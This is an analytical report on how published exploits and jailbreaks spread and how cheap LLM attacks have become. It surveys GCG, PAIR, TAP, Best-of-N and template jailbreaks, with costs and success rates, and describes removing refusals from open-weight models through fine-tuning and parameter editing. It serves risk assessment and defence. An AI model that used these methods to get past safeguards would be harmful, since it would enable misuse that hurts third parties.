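A better design follows the same vulnerability before and after it becomes public, so that its attractiveness to attackers stays constant. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) did this for 18 vulnerabilities used in zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before anyone has disclosed it. Symantec had recorded the programs that customers downloaded on 11 million computers, including programs that nobody recognised as malicious at the time. Once Symantec could identify the malware, Bilge and Dumitras searched the old records for earlier copies. This partly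 answers the objection about detection, because the search could find attacks that had gone unnoticed for months.

Before disclosure, the attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, and between 183 and 85,000 additional malware variants appeared per day. Some would have been the same exploit repackaged, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging alone could explain so large an increase. They think it more likely that other criminals copied exploits that had already worked in real attacks.

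This is strong evidence that a known, working exploit spreads far beyond its first users. It is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing code, because disclosure brings a description of the flaw, a patch attackers can study and often an exploit at about the same time. The increase also has no comparison group. People may discover a zero-day because more attackers have begun to use it, in which case some of the increase would have happened without disclosure.

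*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares vulnerabilities that the finder announced to everyone at once with vulnerabilities that went through coordinated disclosure, where the software's maker hears first. According to their article in the LSE Business Review, the data consisted of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same.

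In marginal-risk terms, immediate publication brought attacks forward without increasing their total number. This is a much milder result than a 15-fold increase, but the two are compatible because they address different questions. Every vulnerability in Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison eventually became public, so their result concerns the timing and manner of disclosure and cannot show what would happen if an exploit were never published. An unchanged total also may not mean unchanged harm, because there may be more victims if the same number of attacks reaches more firms, and because alerts record attempts whether or not they succeed.

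Mitra and Ransbotham infer from the attacks' early end that defenders reacted faster. Cyentia measured the reaction directly, for a different comparison, and found that early exploit code slightly slowed fixes and signatures. These findings are hard to reconcile. Announcing a flaw may alert defenders in a way that releasing code for it does not, or firms may have changed their habits between the two studies. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that immediate publication helped attackers more when many other vulnerabilities were coming out, which suggests that defenders react more slowly when they are busy.

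None of the three studies measures what a weaponised exploit adds when a proof of concept is already public, which would be the closest parallel to an efficiency improvement. Cyentia pools proofs of concept with weaponised exploits, and the other two studies look at disclosure. Suciu and colleagues mention two cases from 2018 in which attackers reportedly did not need a published weaponised exploit. Criminals began attacks within two days of the publication of a proof of concept for a Windows flaw, and technical write-ups of an Internet Explorer flaw led the makers of exploit kits to develop an exploit for it. A weaponised exploit would have saved the attackers work in both cases, but the flaws were valuable enough that they did the work themselves instead of waiting for one.

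### Attackers avoid work

Such eagerness is unusual. Tens of thousands of vulnerabilities were known when Allodi and Etalle reviewed the evidence in 2017, but exploit kits, which once carried five to ten exploits, had settled at three or four. Those few accounted for most attacks, and attackers kept using the same exploits for around 600 days before replacing them on a large scale. The median in Allodi's market sample is larger, which fits this decline because the sample includes kits from 2011, when kits first appeared on the markets, and newer kits tended to carry fewer exploits.

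Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain the pattern by the cost of effort. Their model concerns mass attackers, who want to infect as many machines as possible and do not care whose. An attacker has an exploit that works on a shrinking number of machines, as owners install patches. Building a new exploit requires a large payment up front, while keeping the old one going costs very little. The best policy is to do nothing until the income from the old exploit has dropped far enough. Under simplifying assumptions, the waiting time is:

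T = (1/δ) × log(C/r − G × δ/(λ + δ))

Here C is the cost of building the new exploit and r is the revenue per infected machine, so C/r is the number of machines the attacker must infect to recover the cost. G is the number of additional machines the new exploit would reach, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later. The wait gets longer as C rises and shorter as r or G rises.

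A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no additional machines, because every machine with that version is already vulnerable to the first. G is zero, so attackers should rarely bother with a second exploit. Allodi and colleagues tested this prediction with Symantec's records of more than a million computers over up to three years, from which they built 2.3 million records of pairs of successive attacks. As predicted, the most common pair in every category of software was two attacks on the same vulnerability. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of the pairs used the same exploit.

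The exception is more relevant to small improvements. Attackers used two exploits against Internet Explorer 7, for vulnerabilities that had become public 98 days apart. Allodi and colleagues compared the published code and found that one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the other with different variable names, so it had taken almost no work to build. In the model, when C is close to zero, attackers have no reason to wait and will add a new exploit even if they gain little from it.

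These findings suggest that a published improvement would change what mass attackers do if their present exploit is no longer profitable or if the new one is nearly free to adopt. A weaponised exploit published for free meets the second condition far better than a proof of concept, which leaves the attacker to bear most of C.

The evidence has limits. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) had earlier found that an exploit lasts about two years before a new one replaces it, but it used the same Symantec records, so it adds little independent support. The statistical model in the later paper explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack reached. Targeted attackers, who pick a victim and then look for a way in, may behave quite differently.

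Allodi and colleagues also discuss other explanations. Perhaps only a few people can write exploits and they are short of time, or perhaps attackers have trouble finding suppliers for the parts they need. The researchers think the first is unlikely because several sellers compete on the underground markets. The effect of publishing an exploit depends on which explanation is right. An attacker who sticks with an old exploit because it still makes money has little use for a new one. But a free weaponised exploit removes the obstacle for an attacker who wants a new one and cannot find anyone to write it.

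### Which free tools criminals adopted

Until 2020, the long-running argument over whether researchers should release free attack tools relied mostly on opinion about whether criminals use them. Paul Litvak, then at the security company Intezer, collected data on this. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) describes a program that compiled dozens of open-source attack libraries in every likely configuration, recorded patterns in the resulting code and searched for them in Intezer's malware database. This method finds borrowed code even when nobody has reported the borrowing. Litvak added other tools from published reports.

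ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) counts 129 tools, while The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) counts 109, made up of 80 that Litvak checked for reused code and 29 from reports. The tools' users ranged from ordinary criminal gangs to groups working for governments. The most popular tools were libraries for running code inside another program's memory and programs for controlling a computer remotely.

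Hardly anyone adopted open-source programs for stealing passwords and other credentials. According to ZDNet, Litvak's explanation is that underground forums already offered better ones. Publishing those tools would therefore have had a low marginal risk, for a reason often given in attack papers, which is that attackers already had something at least as good. But the same argument evidently failed for the kinds of tool where criminals did switch to the free version.

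Attackers also rarely used tools with complex features that took a deeper understanding to operate, even when the tools were obviously powerful. Litvak concluded that researchers who release attack tools should make them complicated on purpose or, failing that, build in unusual values that make the code easy for defenders to recognise. The attackers' avoidance of complex tools fits the work-averse model, in which the effort of adopting an attack matters as much as what the attack can do. It also suggests that papers that mainly make attacks more convenient carry different risks from papers that mainly make them more powerful, since convenience mattered more to most of the attackers in Litvak's data.

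Skill varied among them, though, and Litvak described three levels to The Daily Swig. Some groups copied and pasted code with little idea of how it worked, and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. A more sophisticated set, mainly cybercriminals, understood the tools well enough to adapt them. The most capable groups, often linked to governments, built public tools into their own or used them selectively. Turla, one such group, used Metasploit to break in because anyone might be using it, so the victim of a failed attempt could not tell who had made it. A group like that gains cover from a popular tool and could do without the convenience. Ordinary criminals, according to Litvak, use public tools so they can spend their limited resources on something else.

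The map shows who used a tool, but not what they would have done without it. A gang that copied a remote-control library might otherwise have written one in a week, bought one or given up. Code matching is also more likely to detect groups that copy carelessly than groups that rewrite the code, so it may exaggerate how much the free tools matter to beginners compared with experts.

### Exploits written by AI

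These studies cover a period when people wrote exploits by hand. The Cyentia data end in December 2020, and the Symantec records behind the work-averse model are several years older. AI models can now write exploit code, so the delays in these studies, such as the ten months before an exploit reached a kit or the 600 days before attackers replaced it, can't be used to estimate current delays. Exploits were already reaching the Russian market faster each year before AI was involved.

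The work-averse model is still useful here because AI mainly changes one of its terms, C. If a model can turn a public description into a working exploit for a few dollars, C becomes very small for every vulnerability, as it was for the two Internet Explorer flaws. Attackers would then have less reason to keep using an old exploit until it stops being profitable. They might also start attacking vulnerabilities they used to ignore, including many of the about 3,100 in Cyentia's data that had public code but no recorded attacks.

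Easier exploit writing raises the marginal risk of publishing a description or a proof of concept, because turning either into a weapon now takes less work. But it lowers the marginal risk of publishing a weaponised exploit, because an attacker with a capable model could have produced it from the public proof of concept. Fang and colleagues' system for turning jailbreak papers into code suggests the same shift in attacks on AI models.

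The other terms in the model do not change. A second exploit for a program that attackers can already break into does not let them reach more machines. Someone also still has to deliver the exploit to victims and make money from the infected computers. Exploit kits sold partly because they handled delivery, which an AI model that only writes code does not do.

### What carries over to AI models

The pattern of use is probably the finding about software exploits that applies best to AI attacks. Attackers ignored most published exploits and used a few very heavily, and their choice depended a good deal on how little work an exploit required. If misuse of AI models follows the same pattern, most papers on better jailbreaks will barely affect it, and a few that come with easy tools will account for nearly all of the added risk. We could then infer very little about any one paper from the average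 effect. It would also be a mistake to judge a jailbreak tool mainly by its attack success rate, since few attackers used the powerful but complicated tools in Litvak's map.

A work-averse attacker keeps an old attack until it fails. On an open-weight model, the old jailbreak never stops working, so the attacker has little reason to adopt a better one unless switching takes no effort. On a hosted model, the developer may block the old jailbreak within weeks, and the attacker then has to find a replacement. A published variant that gets past the new safeguard is much more useful there than on a model where the original still works. Demand for improvements should therefore be greatest where developers repair their models fastest, although each improvement also stops working sooner there.

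A software patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and Cyentia found that the time this takes varies widely. Organisations needed about 22 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Google's and Microsoft's products, which often update automatically, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Fixes stayed ahead of attacks in all 24 months of the study for Google and Microsoft, but in only three for Siemens and WordPress. Repairs to a hosted model reach users faster than even the fastest of these patches, while existing copies of an open-weight model never receive repairs. Results for software as a whole fall between these two cases and should be adjusted before being applied to either.

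The size of the effects carries over least to AI attacks. A working software exploit puts the attacker inside the victim's computer, where they can soon steal data or demand a ransom. A jailbreak gets an answer from a model the attacker is already allowed to use, and that answer may be only a small part of what the harm requires. A 15-fold increase in exploitation is therefore no basis for predicting a 15-fold increase in harm from a packaged jailbreak, and the figure may overstate the effect of publication even for software.

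Software researchers could make these estimates because the attacks left traces on the victims' side, where Symantec and Fortinet had sensors for millions of customers. The victim of a jailbreak-assisted fraud sees the fraud but not the jailbreak, which is recorded in the logs of the company that hosts the model. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no trace that anyone else can examine.

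## How have published attacks on language models become cheaper and easier to run?

Researchers report how much time and money jailbreaks take, so this is easier to trace than how jailbreaks are used. During 2023, the time needed for an automated jailbreak fell from nearly two hours on a large graphics processor (GPU) to about half a minute, at a cost of about three cents. Later methods have brought less improvement than their headline success rates suggest, at least when researchers compare them under the same conditions. The exception is open-weight models, whose safeguards have kept getting cheaper and easier to remove altogether.

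### Prompts written by hand

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its users soon began to share prompts that got past its refusals. By February 2023, newspapers had reported on the most famous, "Do Anything Now". One website ranked such prompts by readers' votes, and *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included that site's top three in a test of 17 published attacks on nine models. Copying a prompt takes no software and hardly any skill, and an earlier version of *JailbreakRadar* (2024) counts the time it takes as zero.

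One of the three prompts got answers to 99% of forbidden questions from GPT-3.5 and 62% from GPT-4, but none from Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when Chu and colleagues asked them without any jailbreak, so the prompt did worse than a plain question. They think strongly trained models have probably learned to detect fixed prompts like this one. A shared prompt takes almost no effort to use, but someone has to invent a new one once developers react to it.

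### Automated search

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, automated the invention of jailbreaks. It searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when the attacker adds it to a request. The search needs the model's parameters, so it runs only on open-weight models. Robey (2024) reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that one jailbreak takes 1.8 hours and 72 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than any consumer graphics card has. In tests by Chu and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 44% to 87% of questions, depending on the model.

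To use GCG against a hosted model, an attacker has to find a string on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that open-weight models can help attackers find flaws in similar closed ones. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, simulated this transfer with two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Strings found on a very small model worked on 15% of requests to a larger one. As the search went on, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off.

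### Attacks written by other models

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) appeared in October 2023, three months after GCG. It uses one language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, based on the target model's replies. Robey, who helped develop PAIR, reports that a successful jailbreak takes an average of 34 seconds and about $0.03 in query fees, and needs so little memory that it can run on any laptop. PAIR is about 190 times faster than GCG. It also works on hosted models, because it needs only the target's replies. Chu and colleagues found that the two attacks had broadly similar success rates on open-weight models. On Llama 2, for example, PAIR succeeded 48% of the time and GCG 56%, while on ChatGLM3 the rates were 54% and 44%.

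However, PAIR is, strictly speaking, a different attack from GCG rather than a more efficient version of it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter that rejects text unlike anything people normally write. The filter stopped the original GCG but had little effect on PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary sentences. A fix for one would leave the other working, so they exploit different weaknesses. The largest recorded fall in cost therefore came from a new method rather than an improvement to an existing one. TAP, which followed soon after PAIR and widens the same kind of search, is more clearly an efficiency improvement.

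*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) drops the second model and sends many randomly altered copies of the same request until one works. The attack reached a 50% success rate on GPT-4o mini for under $2, and for less than $50 per model it reached over 85% on GPT-4o mini and 66% on GPT-4o. Each additional dollar raised the success rate by less than the one before. On the cheapest models, 95% of the cost came from using another model to check the answers, so a less expensive checker would have lowered the total.

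### Shared benchmarks and packaged software

Two test suites from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, gave researchers common lists of harmful requests and automatic judges to decide whether an attack had worked. HarmBench also collects working code for published attacks so that they can be compared fairly, which saves researchers set-up work. Boreiko and colleagues, for instance, adapted its versions of GCG, PAIR and another attack instead of writing their own.

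Packaged software has since reduced the set-up work further. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, ran GCG from a package on a single GPU, changing only one setting. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, cites garak, a 2024 framework that probes language models for security weaknesses. Where no package exists, AI systems such as the one by Fang and colleagues can turn a paper into running attack code.

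These works document machine time and query fees much better than they document skill. None of them measured how long beginners took to install a package and get it working. In the earlier cost model, c, the cost of an attempt, is well measured, but the fall in the set-up cost F, which matters most to occasional users, is mostly inferred from what the software does.

### What the success rate leaves out

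Most attack papers lead with the attack success rate. In the usual version, a request counts as a success if any one of several attempts works. For an attack with a probability p of working on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works one time in a hundred. Its reported success rate is about 60% if it is allowed 90 attempts. A reader who put 60% into the formula c/p would expect to pay for fewer than two attempts per success, when the real average is 100.

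The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna, a small open-weight model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites the request led one that uses fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points. When they gave both attacks five responses per request, which was fewer than before for the rewriting attack and more for the fictional-scenario attack, the rewriting attack fell 50 points behind. They also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

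Some of the success that papers credit to an attack may come from asking repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same harmful requests 100 times each with no jailbreak. Half of the requests produced at least one successful answer under their stricter judge. A new attack that makes many attempts should therefore have to beat plain repetition, as well as the single refusal that papers often use for comparison.

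An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how its replies are judged. One attack translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when another model checked that the reply was specific and convincing. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies that one judge selected merely translated the request back into English. The test used only 50 requests and three small models, and nobody had checked the stricter judge against human raters in this setting. Still, the 93-point gap is too large to ignore, since an attack is not efficient if its replies are unusable.

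Menon and Cheng propose a correction that takes marks off for additional calls to the target. A successful attack scores:

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

Here K is the number of calls after the first and N is the maximum allowed. An immediate success scores 1, and one that uses the whole allowance scores 0.8. The correction is easy to apply but does not measure cost. PAIR's score fell by exactly a fifth on all three models, the largest reduction the formula permits, because its runs used the whole allowance. The researchers chose the constant, 0.2, that sets the size of this reduction.

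### Measuring attacks by computation

An alternative is to count the arithmetic operations a computer performs during an attack, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). This count doesn't depend on the attacker's GPU, and it can be used to compare an attack that runs a long search with one that sends a few prompts.

Boreiko and colleagues applied this idea to jailbreaks in October 2024 in *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, the first version of their paper. They judged attacks by their total computation and by how far their prompts departed from natural text. They ran five attacks on ten open-weight models, with 300 harmful requests and a protective instruction before each conversation.

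The average success rates were lower than earlier papers had reported. GCG succeeded 28% of the time, PAIR 13%, and two others between 10% and 22%. An attack that combines a hand-written template with a random search was the exception, at 89%. After the researchers added the filter for unnatural text and adapted every attack to it, GCG still succeeded 24% of the time and the template attack 82%. Each attack kept its own rule for when to stop, so the comparison measured them on a common scale but did not require them to use equal resources.

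The template attack also had the highest average success rate in the tests by Chu and colleagues, at 87%. But a ready-made filter cut that rate to zero, while PAIR and TAP still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight defences switched on. So the attack that works most reliably on an unprotected model may be a poor choice when defences are in place.

Researchers disagree about whether making an attack require more computation counts as protection. In a smaller test on Llama 2, Boreiko and colleagues found that two filters each cut the template attack's success rate from 90% to 62%. One filter multiplied the attacker's typical computation by about 1.5 and the other by nearly seven. They argue that the second filter's extra computation gives a false sense of security, since just as many attacks succeed in the end. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead borrow the idea of a "work factor"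 from cryptography, where a system is secure if breaking it takes more effort than any realistic attacker can muster. They suggest that increasing the effort attacks require could protect models, as lowering their success rate does.

Both positions are reasonable, but a defence that depends on cost lasts only until somebody finds a cheaper attack. An efficiency improvement damages this kind of defence most, and also shows the developer that the defence was weaker than it looked.

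### Risk-compute curves

The central tool in *Risk Under Pressure* is the risk-compute curve. It plots the share of requests that an attack has broken against the average computation spent on each request so far. Two numbers summarise a curve:

- the computation needed to break half of the requests;
- the average efficiency, which is the area under the curve divided by the total computation, so that an attack scores higher if it succeeds early.

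Ehghaghi and colleagues plotted these curves for ten open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared GCG, PAIR and a random choice among eight old templates, and allowed each attack ten steps. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on HarmBench.

| Attack | Trillion operations to break half of requests, smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) | The same, larger model (7 billion) | Success within ten steps, larger model |
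|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |

Attacking the larger model costs 20 times as much with GCG, but less than three times as much with the templates. An evaluation that used only GCG would make size look like good protection, but an attacker with a choice would use a template.

By the same figures, GCG on the larger model would have to become about 18 times cheaper just to match the cost of templates that have been public for years. Making it ten times cheaper would be a large improvement, but it would give this attacker no reason to switch from templates unless GCG worked where they did not.

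Success rates also hid changes in the models. The developers of Tulu 3, an open-weight model, released a copy after each stage of training. The templates needed 52.4 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests after the first stage of its training to follow instructions, but only 25.7 trillion after the last. Their success rate rose from 50% to 90% between those stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later stages rewarded other goals at the expense of refusals.

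Training aimed specifically at safety had mixed results. It raised the compute that the templates needed against a small Qwen3 model from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. But GCG broke half of the requests to the safety-trained model, which it had never done on the original. The compute needed to attack the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with cybercrime at the low end and harassment at the high end. An average over all requests can therefore be misleading about the harms that matter most.

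All of these attacks cost little to run. A run of 200 requests took 3 to 10 GPU-hours with GCG and at most one with the other attacks. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives a rental price of $1.59 an hour for a comparable GPU. At that rate, GCG costs at most eight cents per request and the other attacks less than one cent. Only an attacker with a very large number of requests would notice the difference.

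Measuring only computation leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of a banned account. Outsiders also cannot measure computation on a hosted model, because they do not know how much each answer uses. The ten-step limit suits quick attacks better than GCG, which usually runs for hundreds of steps.

### How large are the gains on equal terms?

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead counts calls to the target model. Every attack without access to the model's parameters has to make these calls, and developers of hosted models limit and monitor them. The researchers ran 11 published attacks on five models from Meta and OpenAI, using 200 HarmBench requests and up to 100 calls per request. Dividing the average number of calls by the success rate gives the calls per success, which corresponds to the attempts term in the cost model.

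| Attack | Success rate | Calls to the target per success |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (a model rewrites the request and places it in a scenario) | 98.7% | 4 |
| Best set of hand-written templates (eight calls at most) | 90.7% | under 9 |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 52 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 57 |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 79 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (a model builds up a library of strategies) | 61.7% | 83 |

Of the attacks in the table, PAIR and TAP come closest to being an original and its improved version. TAP needed about a quarter fewer calls per success, but on one of OpenAI's two open-weight models it succeeded on 22.5% of requests, compared with 30.5% for PAIR. AutoDAN-Turbo, a more elaborate system presented in 2025, did no better than PAIR overall. A few templates did better than almost all of the automated attacks, including several designed to replace hand-written prompts.

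ReNeLLM made about a twentieth as many calls to the target as PAIR, a large gain for an attacker worried about detection. But it may call its helper model many times before it contacts the target, and the table omits those calls. He and colleagues found that no attack of this type made the fewest calls to both models. An attacker who runs the helper model on their own computer would care mainly about calls to the target, while one who pays for both would gain less.

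Rankings also depended on the number of calls allowed per request. On a small Llama model, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% with five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% with 100. All the automated attacks used the same small helper model, and a stronger one might improve their results.

Menon and Cheng also found that added complexity helped little. An attack that rewrites the request once, with a single call to the target, succeeded on 16%, 25% and 61% of requests to three small models. PAIR, with 20 steps, succeeded on 17%, 31% and 60%.

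The gain can be small even compared with using no attack. Maple and colleagues applied eleven known attacks to eight open-weight models, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The share rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models but fell for three of the five larger ones. These figures average over good and bad attacks, so they understate what a determined attacker could achieve by trying attacks until one works. They are a better guide to what someone gets from picking a published method without knowing which ones work.

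The tests support a large gain from changing the type of attack and a modest one from refining it, although the second conclusion rests mainly on one pair. The tested models are also weakly defended by the standards of late 2026. AISI's tests showed that the cost of attacking the best-defended hosted models has risen.

### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, for under $200 in computing costs, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). By October 2026, *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* had reported weakening the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for about $9 ($5 for training examples and $4 for training). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since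 the newer model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time and weakening refusals may be easier than removing them. Even so, a drop of about 95% on a larger and more capable model is substantial.

Hosted models have also been vulnerable when their developers let customers retrain them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment that compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's retraining service with ten examples, for less than $0.20. However, a host can screen the training examples or close the service.

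The skill required has probably fallen more than the price. A newer method removes a model's ability to refuse by editing its parameters. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that this used to take a senior data scientist, and that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. A free program needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Alice sells safety testing, so it benefits if the threat seems serious, but *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) also reports that researchers removed the protections of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 within minutes.

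Newer models do not seem to resist tampering much better than older ones. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It scored the harmfulness of each model's answers from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences all scored between 0.86 and 0.90, in both the older Llama 3 family and the newer Qwen3. Size did not help either. In preliminary tests, the same retraining brought a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters to 0.93 and the 8-billion version to 0.83.

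Several research groups have built defences to make the safeguards harder to remove, but Hossain and colleagues found that most had little effect against a full-strength attack. The one that lowered the worst-case score most, by 0.12, also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18, so few people would want to use the protected model. Another test used a deliberately weakened attack, which a real attacker would have no reason to choose, and there one defence reduced harmfulness on a Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07.

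Defences often look stronger in their developers' papers than in independent tests. Developers have reported protections that survive thousands of steps of hostile retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best result under independent attack is several hundred steps, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says the leading methods are consistently undone within dozens of steps.

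Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. This seemed to make models more resistant to retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the apparent resistance with little compute in a model trained on unfiltered data, by changing only how its parameters were expressed. Filtering may therefore add little or no resistance of its own, though it could still keep the knowledge out of the model, at least until someone retrains the model on it.

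### Did cheaper versions replace the originals?

Researchers still use the original attacks. GCG and PAIR both appear as standard attacks in evaluations from the second half of 2026, three years after they came out. This is weak evidence about which methods attackers use, since researchers keep old methods partly to compare new results with earlier ones.

Although early hand-written prompts did poorly on Llama 3, Maple and colleagues found that hand-written role-play prompts and templates were still among the most effective known attacks in October 2026. If a model's developer has not blocked the old templates, automated methods give an attacker little advantage over them and take more work to set up.

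Open-weight models provide the clearest case of replacement. In May 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, listed over 6,000 whose refusals people had removed by editing the parameters, up from about 600 in 2024. According to research cited by Michigan Public, these now outnumber the models whose safeguards people removed by other means. The number of listings does not show how many people use the models, or for what. But the pattern is consistent with the software studies, in which work-averse attackers switched to a new exploit when doing so took almost no effort.

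Each of those listings also spares the next person the work of removing the safeguards. Attackers can already download free versions of open-weight models that answer everything, so a more efficient jailbreak for such a model can hardly change what they do unless nobody has yet removed the safeguards from the one they want.

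## Who makes use of a cheaper attack, and what else holds misuse back?

A more efficient jailbreak adds to misuse only if someone uses it to do harm they would not otherwise have done. That depends on who picks up new attacks and what stops everyone else. Researchers rarely see attackers choose their methods, and the most detailed record of people copying attacks on language models comes from an online game.

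### Players who copied the attacks that beat them

In Tensor Trust, a browser game that researchers released in 2023, each player protected a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model. Players broke into one another's accounts by submitting text that made the model reply "access granted". They could also read the full text of every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked. The designers wanted players to use this information to repair their defences, but expected some to reuse the attacks.

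*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. For each attack a player received, the researchers chose up to five others that had gone to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours but never reached that player. This compares what the same player did with different texts at the same moment, so differences in how active players were cannot explain the result.

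When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time. For matched attacks that players had not received, the rate was 0.03%. The gap was still 8.8 percentage points after adjusting for each text's popularity and for differences between texts. Of the copying within two weeks, 81% happened on the first day.

Players reused failed attacks much less often, at a rate of 0.72%. The rate was 1.0% for near misses, in which the model began with "access granted" but added more words, and the game counted this as a failure. After adjustment, players reused near misses no more often than outright failures. They apparently wanted proof that an attack worked. If people choose jailbreaks in the same way, showing that an attack works on a current model will spread it further than describing a promising method.

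The copied attacks, meaning texts that attackers had received before first using them, also worked more often, succeeding 16.4% of the time compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to try. They made up 8.9% of attacks but 23.2% of successful break-ins.

Players who were already active attackers did most of the copying. The table shows how much more likely players were to reuse an attack that had beaten them than one that had failed.

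| Player's attacks on others in the previous week | Increase in reuse if the attack had succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 percentage points |
| 1 to 9 | 4.5 points |
| 10 to 49 | 8.2 points |
| 50 or more | 17.4 points |

Being beaten made almost no difference to whether a player attacked anyone in the following week (0.07 points), but it did change which text they used if they attacked. Working attacks therefore helped existing attackers and brought in very few new ones.

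Many players also repaired their defences. The owner of a breached account returned within a week in only 27% of 12,531 cases. Of those who returned, 78% changed their defence and 45% used the attack on somebody else, so a good number did both. After a change, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against others. This estimate is based on only 203 breaches and has a plausible range of 13 to 36 points. Players chose when to change their defences and attackers chose whether to try again, so the repairs may not account for all of the fall.

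### How far does the game predict crime?

The preference for attacks that work and take no effort probably carries over to crime, since Allodi and Litvak found a similar preference among users of software exploits. The 10% figure is less likely to carry over, because copying an attack in the game meant pasting a text that had just succeeded, with no risk of arrest or of losing an account. Someone who reads about an algorithm in a paper has to build it first, and has only the paper's claim that it works. Some of the copying was also personal, since a third of the reused attacks were sent to targets that included the player who had originally sent them.

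The near absence of newcomers is weaker evidence. Only 77 of the 3,244 players who attacked others had received an attack before making their first one, and six of those first attacks used a received text. Anyone who joined the game could start attacking at once, and attacking was part of the fun, so few people can have stayed out for lack of a working attack. Outside the game, that lack may be holding back some would-be offenders, and the records cannot show how many.

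Chen and colleagues list further limits. The players chose to take part and played for virtual money, and the models dated from 2023. The records show that an attack reached an account but not whether its owner opened the entry. Nobody assigned attacks at random, though comparing the same text across different players makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to taste.

### What real offenders have used

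The companies that host models can see some misuse directly. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which was the strongest sign of a dangerous attacker on Anthropic's risk scale.

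The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more attackers of low or moderate skill using the model for live operations as well as preparation, although they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28). This suggests that existing attackers are taking on more serious work without becoming more skilled. These figures are weak evidence about the number of new attackers, because Anthropic selected the accounts for which it had enough detail.

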